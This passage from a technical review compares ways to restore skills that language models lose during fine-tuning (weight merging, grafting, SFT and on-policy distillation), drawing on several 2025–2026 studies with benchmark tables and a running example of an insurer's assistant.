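The best merge beat the distilled student on code and instruction following and was slightly behind on mathematics. It weighted the three task vectors by 0.60, 0.62 and 0.80, about twice the one-third that each gets in an equal average. The choice of weights mattered even more for two Qwen3-4B specialists in mathematics and code. The equal average scored 36.75 and the chosen merge 53.34, compared with 52.46 for ordinary distillation and 53.79 for the best trained student. A company that tries only the equal average could therefore miss a good merge.

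Training the merged SmolLM3 model further with distillation lowered its score in all five versions tried, and the simplest had fallen to 30.54 after 50 updates. Liu and colleagues attribute this to updates for one area damaging another through shared weights. They raised the merged model's score slightly, to 33.03, by training on mathematics separately and adding one eighth of the resulting weight change. But the mathematics score barely changed, and larger fractions gave 32.0, 32.3, 31.2 and 31.8 with no clear trend, so the improvement may be noise.

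They also give a way to detect a bad merge without scoring any answers. If the models are close enough, the merged model's log-probabilities should shift by the weighted sum of the specialists' shifts. With every task vector at 0.75 strength, that sum explained 93.5% of the variation. At 1.5 strength, it explained only 55.7%, and the average score dropped to 22.48. The test covers only the sampled prompts, and a good fit doesn't guarantee that the Fisher approximation holds.

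These specialists each started from the same model and were trained separately. The insurer has two successive versions of one model, so their weights are related differently.

### Repairing a model trained in four stages

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare merging and distillation on successive checkpoints. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, then on answering questions with a search tool, then on customer service for an online shop, and finally on following instructions. Every stage used reinforcement learning, and the search and customer service stages began with SFT to teach the format of tool calls.

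The team then tried three repairs. For distillation, the final model was the student and the checkpoints saved at the end of each of the four stages were its teachers, each grading the student's answers to prompts from its own area. For SFT, the team trained a separate specialist for each area from the base model, collected about 560,000 of the specialists' successful answers, and fine-tuned the final model on them. The team calls this SDFT, but it is off-policy and unrelated to the method of Shenfeld and colleagues. For merging, the team averaged the same four checkpoints equally.

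| Model | AIME 2026 | Search questions | Retail tasks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.46 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After mathematics | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.33 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After shopping | 6.04 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instruction following | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Final model, distilled | 21.25 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Final model, SFT | 22.29 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
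| Average of four checkpoints | 14.79 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |

The shopping stage caused most of the losses, lowering the search score from 45.2 to 14.6 and the AIME score from 23.33 to 6.04. Instruction training then raised the search score to 33.5 without using any search prompts. The shopping stage had evidently suppressed much of the search skill rather than deleted it, and both merging and distillation rely on skills surviving in this way.

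Distillation gave the best balance. It restored search to the search checkpoint's score, recovered about 70% of the loss on AIME, and left IFEval unchanged. Retail fell by about two points, which is roughly the variation between repeated runs. SFT restored mathematics and search slightly better but lowered IFEval by 31 points, even though more of its training examples came from instruction following than from any other area.

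Merging improved mathematics and search too, but it cost ten points on IFEval and more than half of the retail score. The arithmetic accounts for some of this. If $d_1$ to $d_4$ are the weight changes made during the four stages, each checkpoint contains all the changes up to that point, so the equal average is

$$\theta_0 + d_1 + \tfrac{3}{4}d_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}d_3 + \tfrac{1}{4}d_4$$

Averaging with equal weights favors the oldest skills, because it keeps mathematics training at full strength, shopping at half and instruction following at a quarter. Yet the AIME score reached only 14.79, presumably because the later changes still interfered with mathematics.

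Other mixtures raised some scores and lowered others. With 60% of the weight on the search checkpoint, search rose to 44.5 and retail fell to 0.89. With 60% on the instruction checkpoint, IFEval reached 79.5 and AIME fell to 0.83. The paper also lists a second equal mixture of four checkpoints with much lower scores, including 10.3 on search and 3.57 on retail, and doesn't explain the difference. Merging trailed distillation on all four tests in both cases. But the team tried only seven linear mixtures, and neither TIES nor a Fisher merge, so these results don't show the best that merging can do.

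The size of the weight changes may explain why merging did worse here than in Qiu's experiment. Qiu's experts stayed very close to the student they came from. In *ACLArena*, the SFT phases changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning or distillation did, and the Fisher approximation becomes less reliable as the weights move further.

Distillation also had to be modified. In a trial on search, training with plain reverse KL collapsed until every answer ran to the length limit and none had a valid format. The teacher had given very low probability to connecting words and to the tokens that end an answer, so those tokens had advantages around −10. Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain. With forward KL alone, training was stable but the student learned less.

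In a further test, only the old skill, search, had a teacher. The student was the checkpoint from the end of the shopping stage, and the teacher was the search checkpoint. Search rose from 14.6 to 48.4, above the teacher's own 45.2, but retail fell from 34.0 to 15.8. The paper describes the shopping skill as largely preserved, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of more than half. Retail held up much better in the main comparison, where the shopping checkpoint was also a teacher. Four other scores for this model, including IFEval, are identical to those of the SFT repair in the main comparison. Two different models are very unlikely to match on all four, so this is probably a copying error and those scores are best ignored.

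Wang and colleagues propose training separate weights for each skill instead of combining the skills in one set. They freeze a model that has learned all four areas through SFT, train a small LoRA add-on for each area, and switch between the add-ons according to the tools available. This method scored 21.04 on AIME, 49.7 on search, 32.9 on retail and 85.0 on IFEval. It works if the software can tell which add-on a request needs, but some requests may need more than one, such as when an insurer's customer asks for a claims decision and a letter written in lowercase in the same message.

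### When merging beat self-distillation

The strongest result for merging comes from *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan, 2026). They compare merging with the method Shenfeld and colleagues use, in which the teacher is a copy of the same model that also sees the solution. They did not test an earlier checkpoint as the teacher.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B learned from 1,533 worked solutions to contest problems that it had failed on all 16 attempts. The new-task score came from 111 similar problems, and the old-task score was the average of three other mathematics contests. Before merging, neither SFT nor self-distillation improved on the original model. Interpolating the SFT model's weights back toward the original's raised both scores. Self-distillation had looked better than SFT before merging, but the advantage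 disappeared once each was merged with the original.

The team then changed where the new training takes place. In a method they call grafting, an earlier checkpoint such as the base model learns the new material, and the chat model receives the resulting weight change:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{donor, trained}} - \theta_{\text{donor}})$$

The donor is the earlier checkpoint. The insurer would train the base version of its model on the claims manuals and add the resulting change in weights to the chat version, which never trains on the manuals. Wu and colleagues argue that a heavily post-trained model tends to process new material with its existing skills, so training changes the weights behind those skills. In their simplified model with two sets of weights, one per skill, if the old skill's weights handle 10% of the new task, their updates are 0.11 times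 as large as those to the new skill's weights. At 40%, the ratio is 0.67.

Tests with OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints from every stage, fit this account. The base model was a better donor than the checkpoint after SFT, which was better than the one after DPO. Training the finished model directly was worst. Checkpoints from before the end of pre-training were better donors than the base model, though the improvement was not steady. Many developers release a base model, but few release these earlier checkpoints.

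Grafting also worked for teaching new facts. The team invented 1,125 facts about a fictional world, wrote each as a question in eight ways, and mixed these questions with the worked mathematics solutions. SFT taught the model the facts but reduced its mathematical ability, while self-distillation preserved that ability but taught fewer facts. Grafting reached 99.5% accuracy on the facts with no loss in mathematics, after the team used Fisher information to find and remove the directions of weight change most harmful to old behavior. Removing 0.1% of the directions was enough.

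Fisher merging, by contrast, added no new facts. The Fisher information for the old skill was usually so much larger than for the new facts that the average stayed close to the old weights, as in the one-weight example, where merging kept only a tenth of the change. Removing a few harmful directions and keeping the rest worked far better than weighting every direction.

Grafting was also about ten times faster per update than self-distillation, because the student didn't have to generate answers. But choosing a mixture required searching over nine learning rates, five training lengths and a range of values for λ. In the mathematics experiments, the "old" tests were also mathematics contests, so they measured whether learning spread to similar problems more than whether unrelated behavior was preserved. None of the experiments tested instruction following or refusals.

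Weights can also be merged after on-policy training. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang and colleagues moved the weights of a model that had forgotten skills during self-distillation halfway back to their earlier values. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 58.72% to 62.25%, close to the 62.83% of the model trained with reinforcement learning. On a logic test, the same step raised the score from 74.50% to 76.42%, and keeping only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix raised it to 79.38%.

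## Does the student have to write the training text itself?

On-policy distillation is slow mainly because the student has to keep writing new answers. The insurer could avoid this by keeping the original download as the teacher, having it answer the same few thousand chat requests once, and training the new assistant on the stored answers with SFT. Defenders of on-policy training argue that training on stored answers doesn't prepare a model for its own mistakes. Critics reply that on-policy training looks better mostly because researchers compared it with badly tuned SFT.

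### How errors compound

The case against stored answers comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Recordings of a good driver show a car in the middle of the road, so a program that learned from them has no example to follow when it drifts toward the edge, and it's likely to make another mistake. Similarly, if the download's stored letters all open with "dear" and the assistant opens with "Please", nothing in the stored text shows how to continue.

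Suppose the program makes an error with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and that in the worst case it gets every step wrong after its first error. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The bound on wrong steps grows with the square of the length. With one error per thousand steps, it is about 5 wrong steps out of 100, but about 500 out of 1,000.

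Now suppose the program trains in the situations its own actions lead to, and has the same error rate there. If each error leads to at most $u$ wrong steps before the program recovers, the bound is $u\varepsilon T$. With $u = 3$, the bound is 0.3 wrong steps out of 100 and 3 out of 1,000.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) turned this idea into a method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the labels collected so far. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Thinking Machines names it as an inspiration for on-policy distillation, which replaces the expert's labels with the teacher's probabilities.

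The smaller bound depends on the model being able to recover from its errors. It can correct a slip in a long calculation, but if it opens a letter with a capital P, the letter has already failed a test for all-lowercase text. On a pass-or-fail test, an answer can fail only once, so errors add at most $\varepsilon T$ to the failure rate whether or not the student wrote the training text. The quadratic bound is therefore of little use for short chat answers.

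Xie and colleagues prove a related result for distillation. Let $L$ be the total KL divergence per answer, either forward KL on the teacher's answers or reverse KL on the student's. The success rates of teacher and student then differ by at most $\sqrt{L/2}$, so a total of 0.02 nats limits the difference to 10 percentage points, whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. Longer answers usually have a larger $L$, but the bound doesn't otherwise depend on length. It assumes a low loss on new prompts, which a low loss on the stored answers doesn't guarantee.

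### Training a model on its own answers

Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer Tülu 3 prompts, then trained the same model on the stored answers with SFT. Its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate, even though the model had nothing to learn from the answers on average, because its probabilities already matched the source. Lowering the learning rate steadily to zero limited the fall but, as in the company-documents runs, didn't undo it.

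The laboratory suggests a possible explanation: each batch is a finite sample that differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first update would change the model a little. The stored answers would then no longer come from the current model, making the training off-policy and causing errors to accumulate.

The model opens the earlier lowercase letter with "Please" 60% of the time and with "dear" and "hi" 20% each. When a stored answer starts with "Please", SFT raises that token's logit by 0.4 and lowers the other two by 0.2 each, before scaling by the learning rate. When it starts with "dear", SFT raises "dear" by 0.8 and lowers "Please" by 0.6. These changes cancel over many answers but not within one batch, which is where the noise comes from. In on-policy distillation from an identical teacher, every token's advantage is exactly zero, so the model doesn't change.

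That is an advantage near the end of a repair, when student and teacher almost agree, but it comes from using the teacher's probabilities. Training the student to match the teacher's full distribution on stored text would also produce no update when the two models agree. The experiment is therefore good evidence against plain SFT but weaker evidence that the student must write the text.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison with four chat models of one to eight billion weights. They trained each model on checkable instructions, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average loss in performance on the other tasks, which included two safety tests. The SFT answers came from Llama-3.3-70B, and the reinforcement learning method was GRPO. The table shows the losses for the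 two larger models in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
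| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT on Countdown also made Llama-3.1-8B worse at ordinary conversation. Before training, the model's answers on AlpacaEval, a chat test, beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. After SFT they never did, while after GRPO they did 42.0% of the time.

Chen and his co-authors also tried SFT on correct answers that each model had written before training, but this helped surprisingly little. Averaged over the three tasks and the two smallest models, scores on other tasks fell by 17 points with the model's own answers, 21 with the larger model's and less than one with GRPO. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass over the data avoided most of the forgetting. SFT on answers saved during a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

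Chen and colleagues attribute the protection against forgetting to on-policy data, after checking two other explanations. Removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instructions. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler method that doesn't compare answers with one another, generally slowed learning but kept forgetting low.

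Learning rates may explain part of the gap in the small models. Their default rate was 10⁻⁴, and reducing it to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting but also lowered the score on the new task. For a slightly larger Qwen model, Xie and colleagues got the best SFT results at 1 or 2 × 10⁻⁵. But SFT still did heavy damage to the models in the table, which were trained at 5 × 10⁻⁶, the rate Xie's team selected for Qwen3-8B.

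### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its original behavior. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of combinations of settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left old skills almost unchanged, while SFT improved on the new task at the expense of old skills. They compared only the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old skills, so bad tuning can't easily explain the difference.

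The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this KL accounted for 71% of the variation in the language models' forgetting and 96% in a toy problem, where the size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%.

The toy network had learned to classify clothing and to recognize whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many labelings were equally good. SFT on an arbitrary one, such as "0" for every even digit, made the network forget a lot about clothing. The team calculated the correct labeling closest to what the network already did, and SFT on those fixed labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's performance on both tasks.

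So fixed data was harmless when it described a solution close to the original model. On this account, training on a model's own answers works because it tends to find such solutions. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that it finds the closest solution under idealized conditions that real networks don't generally meet.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between distance and forgetting. The correlation across their runs was 0.52, so distance accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, training on its own answers moved it less than training on the larger model's answers (39 vs. 48 nats) but lowered its scores on other tasks more (34.6 vs. 28.9 points).

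A repair aims to restore the old behavior without losing the new knowledge. SFT on the downloaded model's answers and on-policy distillation both train the student to behave like the downloaded model. If distance alone determined the side effects, the student should lose about the same amount of new knowledge with either method once both had restored the old behavior equally well.

### Giving SFT a fair chance

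Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, carried out the most careful comparison of the two. They trained specialists from a common starting model with reinforcement learning, then taught the specialists' skills to a fresh copy of that model. One group of specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other covered database queries, a simulated household and online shopping. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights and tested them on 11 benchmarks.

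The team tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The best rate for SFT was between 1.6 and 13 times the best rate for on-policy distillation, so a shared rate would have disadvantaged one of them. For Qwen3-8B, the choice of rate alone changed SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points.

Besides SFT and on-policy distillation, the team tested two intermediate methods. Soft distillation trains the student to match the specialists' full probabilities on their stored text. In the hybrid, the student writes its own responses, but the earlier turns of each task come from a specialist's recording. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. "Recovered" is the share of the specialists' gains that the student acquired, and "untrained" is the average change, in points, on skills that no specialist was trained on.

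| Method | Mixed skills: recovered | Untrained | GPU-hours | Agent tasks: recovered | Untrained | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 98.2% | −3.0 | 26 | 99.0% | −2.0 | 18 |
| Soft distillation | 97.3% | −1.6 | 52 | 97.6% | −3.3 | 26 |
| Hybrid | 96.9% | −0.6 | 161 | 97.8% | +0.2 | 356 |
| On-policy distillation | 97.9% | −0.8 | 383 | 99.3% | +0.6 | 416 |

All four methods taught the new skills about equally well. Across all four models, the methods differed by at most 4.6 percentage points in the share recovered. On-policy distillation used 14.8 times as many GPU-hours as SFT for the mixed skills and 23.1 times as many for the agent tasks.

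Those ratios leave out the compute used to generate the specialists' text, which was 13.6 and 45.3 GPU-hours. If a company generates the text for a single run, counting that compute lowers the ratios to about 9.7 and 6.6. A repair can also be short. At the study's rate for mixed skills, 100 on-policy updates would take about 71 GPU-hours, or less with shorter answers.

On-policy distillation generally preserved untrained skills better than SFT. Qwen3-8B lost 2.2 fewer points with on-policy distillation than with SFT in one setting and 2.6 fewer in the other. Across the eight combinations of model and setting, on-policy distillation preserved more in six, and the average loss was 2.5 points, compared with 3.6 for SFT. Xie and colleagues note that the advantage is modest and inconsistent. It also varies by skill. When Qwen3.5-4B learned the agent tasks, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics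 competition, fell from 68.1% to 48.7% with SFT and to 53.3% with on-policy distillation. Its IFEval score barely changed with either method.

The difference was much larger with more distant teachers. When specialists with eight billion weights taught a 1.7-billion-weight student the agent tasks, SFT recovered 99.3% of their gains and on-policy distillation recovered 73.3%. But untrained skills fell by 14.8 points with SFT and by only 3.3 with on-policy distillation. In the insurer's case, a repair would leave knowledge of the manuals untrained, so a similar loss could defeat the purpose of the original training.

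### Four published comparisons, run again

Xie's team also repeated four published comparisons, each named after the method its paper introduced. The scores are averages in percent.

| Comparison | Task | Published SFT | Published on-policy | Repeated SFT | Repeated on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | Mathematics, code and instructions | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| SKD | Grade-school mathematics | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
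| TCOD | Simulated household tasks | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| ReOPD | Mathematics with Python | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

The published advantages over SFT ranged from 5.5 to 34.3 points, but when the experiments were repeated they ranged from 0.1 to 2.8. Some of the original setups clearly put SFT at a disadvantage. The SKD code trained the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, and it used the same learning rate for both methods. In the household tasks, the software's default was to train only on the last message. When SFT was trained on every action in an episode instead, it reached 65.7% even before tuning.

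In the Open-MOPD comparison, better training text helped SFT more than tuning did. Tuning added 1.3 points, and replacing unfiltered output from other models with correct answers from the specialists added another 7.0. The averages were then nearly tied, but on-policy distillation still led on IFEval, by 75.2% to 70.9%. In three of the four comparisons, the team tuned on the same benchmarks it reported, so those SFT scores may be slightly too high.

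Filtering is a bigger obstacle for a company. In the main study, every method used prompts that a specialist had answered correctly, and SFT trained on those correct answers. Without the filter, SFT recovered 6.5 and 7.0 percentage points less of the specialists' gains with Qwen3-8B, while the on-policy and hybrid methods recovered 0.5 to 1.6 points less. To filter stored answers for tone or refusals, the insurer would again need its own grader.

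The study's best Qwen3-8B merges recovered about 99% of the specialists' gains. They changed untrained skills by −1.1 and +0.7 points, close to the changes from on-policy distillation. The best Qwen3-1.7B merges recovered 87% of the gains on average. Merging worked better for the mixed skills (97% across the four models) than for the overlapping agent tasks (88%).

An equal average also did poorly for the Qwen3-8B specialists in mixed skills, recovering only 54% of their gains on the validation questions. In another merge, a coefficient of 1.3 for the mathematics specialist recovered 83% of its gain in mathematics, but raising the coefficient to 1.6 caused a loss larger than the entire gain.

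### From merging experts to repairing a damaged model

Each student in Xie's study began as the model its teachers came from, and it had no recently learned facts that those teachers lacked. Training on manuals has moved the insurer's assistant away from its teacher, and the assistant needs to keep what it learned from them. The study didn't test that situation or refusals.

Some of the study's evidence still applies, because the teacher and student are closely related in both situations. The study makes it plausible that well-tuned SFT could restore instruction following about as well as on-policy distillation, with less compute. It is much less reassuring about the manuals, because SFT tended to do worse on untrained skills. In *ACLArena*, which did repair a damaged model, SFT lowered the IFEval score by 31 points, though its training text came from separate specialists.

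### A teacher's own training matters too

In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) add to the evidence from *Denser ≠ Better* that a student can write all its own training text and still forget. They trained base models on mathematics, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning. They then used the trained models as teachers for on-policy distillation into fresh copies of the same base models. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, on seven tests outside mathematics, including IFEval.

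| Base model | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from SFT teacher | Distilled from RL teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.95 | +1.03 | −0.21 | +1.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.50 | +0.23 | −2.72 | −0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.88 | +0.66 | −2.15 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | −2.83 | +0.75 | −4.14 | +0.75 |

Students largely inherited their teachers' forgetting. The Qwen3-8B student with an SFT-trained teacher forgot even more than its teacher. Both Qwen3-8B students improved at mathematics by 13 to 14 points, so learning more doesn't explain the difference in forgetting. This fits the toy result in *RL's Razor*, where the solution a model learned mattered more than the source of its training data.

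A more capable teacher didn't prevent the damage. Qwen3-8B-Base scored about the same as the reinforcement-trained Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics and higher outside it. But using Qwen3-8B-Base as the teacher for Qwen2.5-7B lowered the student's scores both in mathematics and outside it.

Some of the problem was a difference in style. The SFT-trained teachers had learned to open with words like "Okay" and "Alright", which weren't among the students' 16 most likely first tokens. Ignoring the teachers' feedback on the first token raised the students' mathematics scores by 3.4 points on average and barely changed their scores on the other tests.

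Xu and colleagues also found that forgetting was more consistently linked to how far a model's predictions moved on the other tests than to how far they moved on mathematics. During a repair, a company can therefore measure how far the assistant's predictions move on questions about the manuals while the assistant is trained on chat requests.

### An experiment that would decide it

The usual comparison between SFT and on-policy distillation changes both the training text and the loss. A fair test would vary them separately. It would start from a model whose chat behavior has badly eroded, like the one Thinking Machines trained on documents alone, and use the originally downloaded model as the teacher. All versions would use the same chat prompts. Four of them would pair each source of text, teacher or student, with each loss, forward or reverse KL, computed from the teacher's full probabilities.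 A fifth would be plain SFT on the teacher's answers, and in a sixth the student would write new answers only once per pass over the data.

Each version would get the same number of tuning runs, scored on prompts outside the final test. The researchers would then compare knowledge of the documents among versions that had recovered the same IFEval score, and count the compute used to generate the text. They would also need a larger test than IFEval. When two models score near 80%, a test needs about 3,200 prompts for a two-point difference between them to equal two standard errors.

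If SFT or soft distillation kept as much document knowledge as the on-policy versions, a company could write one set of answers and reuse it for every repair. If only the versions with student-written text kept that knowledge, the extra GPU-hours would be justified. The sixth version would show how many GPU-hours a company could save by collecting new answers less often.

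## Which prompts bring old behavior back, and what the repair costs the new skill

A repair needs prompts whether the student or the teacher writes the training text. The insurer doesn't have the prompts that the model's developer used in post-training, so it must use public collections, which may miss the situations where the old behavior would appear. The original model it downloaded also wasn't trained on the claims manuals, so using that model as the teacher could undo part of what the assistant has just learned.

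Thinking Machines recovered most of the remaining loss in instruction following by using chat prompts unrelated to its documents, and the score on questions about the company also rose. In *ACLArena*, however, the student lost more than half of its retail skill when the search checkpoint was the only teacher.

### A second teacher for the new skill

A common safeguard is to send prompts about the new skill to a second teacher, a copy of the model frozen just before the repair. For the insurer, this copy would score answers about claims, and the original downloaded model would score the rest. Because the copy starts identical to the student, it affects the student's training only once the repair has changed how the student answers claims questions.

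Even with prompts routed this way, a teacher can still affect the student's performance on other teachers' prompts. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) combined a mathematics specialist with a second model that was better at science and instruction following. The specialist graded only answers to mathematics prompts. Yet as the share of those prompts rose from one half to 25 in 27, the student's scores in science, coding and IFEval all fell toward the specialist's lower scores.

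This spillover was strongest when teacher and student shared a base model, as an earlier checkpoint and its successor always do. That helps the insurer if its prompts don't match the lost behavior, but distilling from the original download could also weaken skills that the repair prompts don't cover.

### Repairing a role-play model and a medical model

*Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests two-teacher repair on two specialized chat models. The researchers made the first by training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 300,000 role-play conversations drawn from novels. The second was a public medical model that other developers made from Qwen3-8B with SFT and reinforcement learning. In each case, the original Qwen model was the teacher for general behavior, and the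 specialized model was the teacher for its own domain.

Qwen's post-training data isn't public, so the team sampled 10,000 general prompts from an open NVIDIA collection, in proportion to its categories. About 80% of the sample is science and technical questions, and only about 290 prompts are chat. The team also used another 10,000 prompts from each domain.

CaMOPD is the team's modified version of two-teacher distillation. The SFT row is an off-policy baseline trained on answers that both teachers had written.

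| Model | Role-play: IFEval | Role-play: nine general tests | Role-play: domain | Medical: IFEval | Medical: nine general tests | Medical: domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.18 | 53.39 | 30.92 | 84.66 | 53.36 | 48.13 |
| Specialized | 67.65 | 30.88 | 41.08 | 48.98 | 41.02 | 54.54 |
| SFT on teachers' answers | 75.97 | 42.12 | 40.31 | 48.61 | 41.78 | 53.82 |
| Ordinary two-teacher distillation | 79.67 | 43.78 | 42.86 | 48.06 | 42.29 | 54.79 |
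| CaMOPD | 80.41 | 49.07 | 45.00 | 59.89 | 45.84 | 54.71 |

In role-play, SFT recovered 54% of the IFEval loss, the ordinary method 77%, and CaMOPD 82%. The difference between the last two is four prompts out of 541. In medicine, SFT and the ordinary method recovered nothing and CaMOPD recovered 31%, so having the student write its own text was not enough to recover the loss there.

IFEval also overstates how well the role-play repair worked. Role-play training had cut the model's Arena-Hard creative writing score from 65.8 to 4.2. The ordinary method raised it only to 13.7 and CaMOPD to 33.3.

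The repair mostly preserved the new skills on the tests in the table. Role-play improved beyond its teacher's level, perhaps because good role-play also depends on general writing ability. But the medical column averages only two exams. A later paper from the same company added PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, on which the CaMOPD model scored 68.79%, down from 73.81% before the repair.

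### Do the two teachers work against each other?

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary two-teacher training partly to conflicting gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a loss fastest. If the gradients of two losses have a negative dot product, a small gradient step that lowers one loss raises the other. The dot products between the general and domain gradients were mostly negative during ordinary training. CaMOPD therefore uses separate updates for the two, with three on general prompts followed by one on domain prompts.

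Some of this conflict is unavoidable, because the domain teacher is the student's own starting point. Let $g$ be the gradient of the general loss and $F_d$ the Fisher information on domain prompts. After one recovery step with learning rate $\eta$, the weights have moved by $-\eta g$, and the gradient of the domain loss is approximately $F_d(-\eta g)$. The dot product of the two gradients, if $g$ has barely changed, is

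$$g^{\top}F_d(-\eta g) = -\eta\, g^{\top}F_d\, g \le 0$$

So even a successful repair would produce negative dot products early on, because the second teacher is there to hold the student back. *Open-MOPD* (2026) looked for conflict instead by having three teachers score the same tokens in the student's answers. Strong disagreement was rare, and the study concludes that it was unlikely to be the main obstacle. This result is a reason to be cautious about the conflict explanation, although teachers can agree on most tokens and still pull shared weights in different directions.

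CaMOPD also selects which answers to learn from. It scores each answer to a general prompt by the average absolute advantage of its tokens. For domain answers it counts only positive advantages, so that it doesn't prioritize penalties on wording that is already acceptable. It then keeps the smallest group of answers whose scores make up 80% of the total. If four answers score 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, it keeps the first two. Finally, it doubles the advantages of the general answers it kept.

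The team added these changes one at a time. The table shows the average on the nine general tests.

| Version | Role-play | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-teacher distillation | 43.78 | 42.29 |
| Three general samples per domain sample | 46.10 | 43.19 |
| Separate general and domain updates | 46.51 | 44.63 |
| Doubled advantages on high-gap general answers | 47.21 | 44.94 |
| Low-gap answers dropped (full CaMOPD) | 49.07 | 45.84 |

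In role-play, using a larger share of general samples accounted for 2.3 of the 5.3 points gained, and separating the updates accounted for only 0.4. In medicine, separating the updates accounted for 1.4 of the 3.6 points gained, more than any other change. A company trying this could start by raising the share of general samples, although doing so lowered the role-play model's score in its own domain by 0.9 points.

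### Nearly the same prompts, a better medical repair

There is strong evidence that the 10,000 general prompts were suitable, despite the medical model's poor recovery. In *Recovering General Capabilities via Uncertainty-Calibrated Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a nearly identical set of general prompts and a medical model with the same starting scores. They raised IFEval from 48.98% to 71.53%, recovering 63% of the loss, and the average score on three medical tests did not change.

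Their method samples one answer to each prompt normally and several more at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. It keeps an extra answer only if the average of its positive advantages is at least as large as the ordinary answer's. A damaged model that rarely follows a formatting instruction may follow it in one of these more varied answers, and the teacher can then reinforce that behavior.

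A second filter usually skips updates that would suppress a token that is plausible under the teacher or reinforce an implausible one. In the role-play experiments, the sampling changes improved general scores much more than this filter did.

More sampling may account for part of the medical result. The new method drew about 237,000 answers over the medical run, while CaMOPD's settings produce about 61,000. In role-play, Liu and colleagues also tested the ordinary method with eight answers per prompt, the same number their own method uses. The ordinary method's IFEval score rose from 78.00% to 80.22%, which closed three quarters of the gap to the new method's 80.96%. They ran this check only for role-play, so the medical gain could come from better selection or from more answers.

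### Restoring short answers with mathematics problems

Raj and colleagues restored lost behaviors with prompts that looked nothing like those behaviors. Training their Indian-language model to score well with a judge model had made it wordy. When asked to copy a name or date from a passage, it answered in a full sentence, and its scores on these extraction tests fell by 24 to 38 points. It also stopped translating reliably into English. The share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the model copied the source text.

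The teacher was the checkpoint from before the judge training. The 29,988 prompts were mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions in English and eight Indian languages, with no extraction, translation or code. Training on them still produced the 81% recovery across six benchmarks where scores had fallen. Translation returned to its earlier level within measurement error. On the four extraction tests, distillation recovered an average of 84% of the loss, compared with 41% for averaging the weights of the two checkpoints.

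The team did not use a second teacher to preserve the gains that judge training had produced. The model kept all of its 8.8-point gain on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics. It kept only a third of its 5.8-point gain on GPQA Diamond, a science test.

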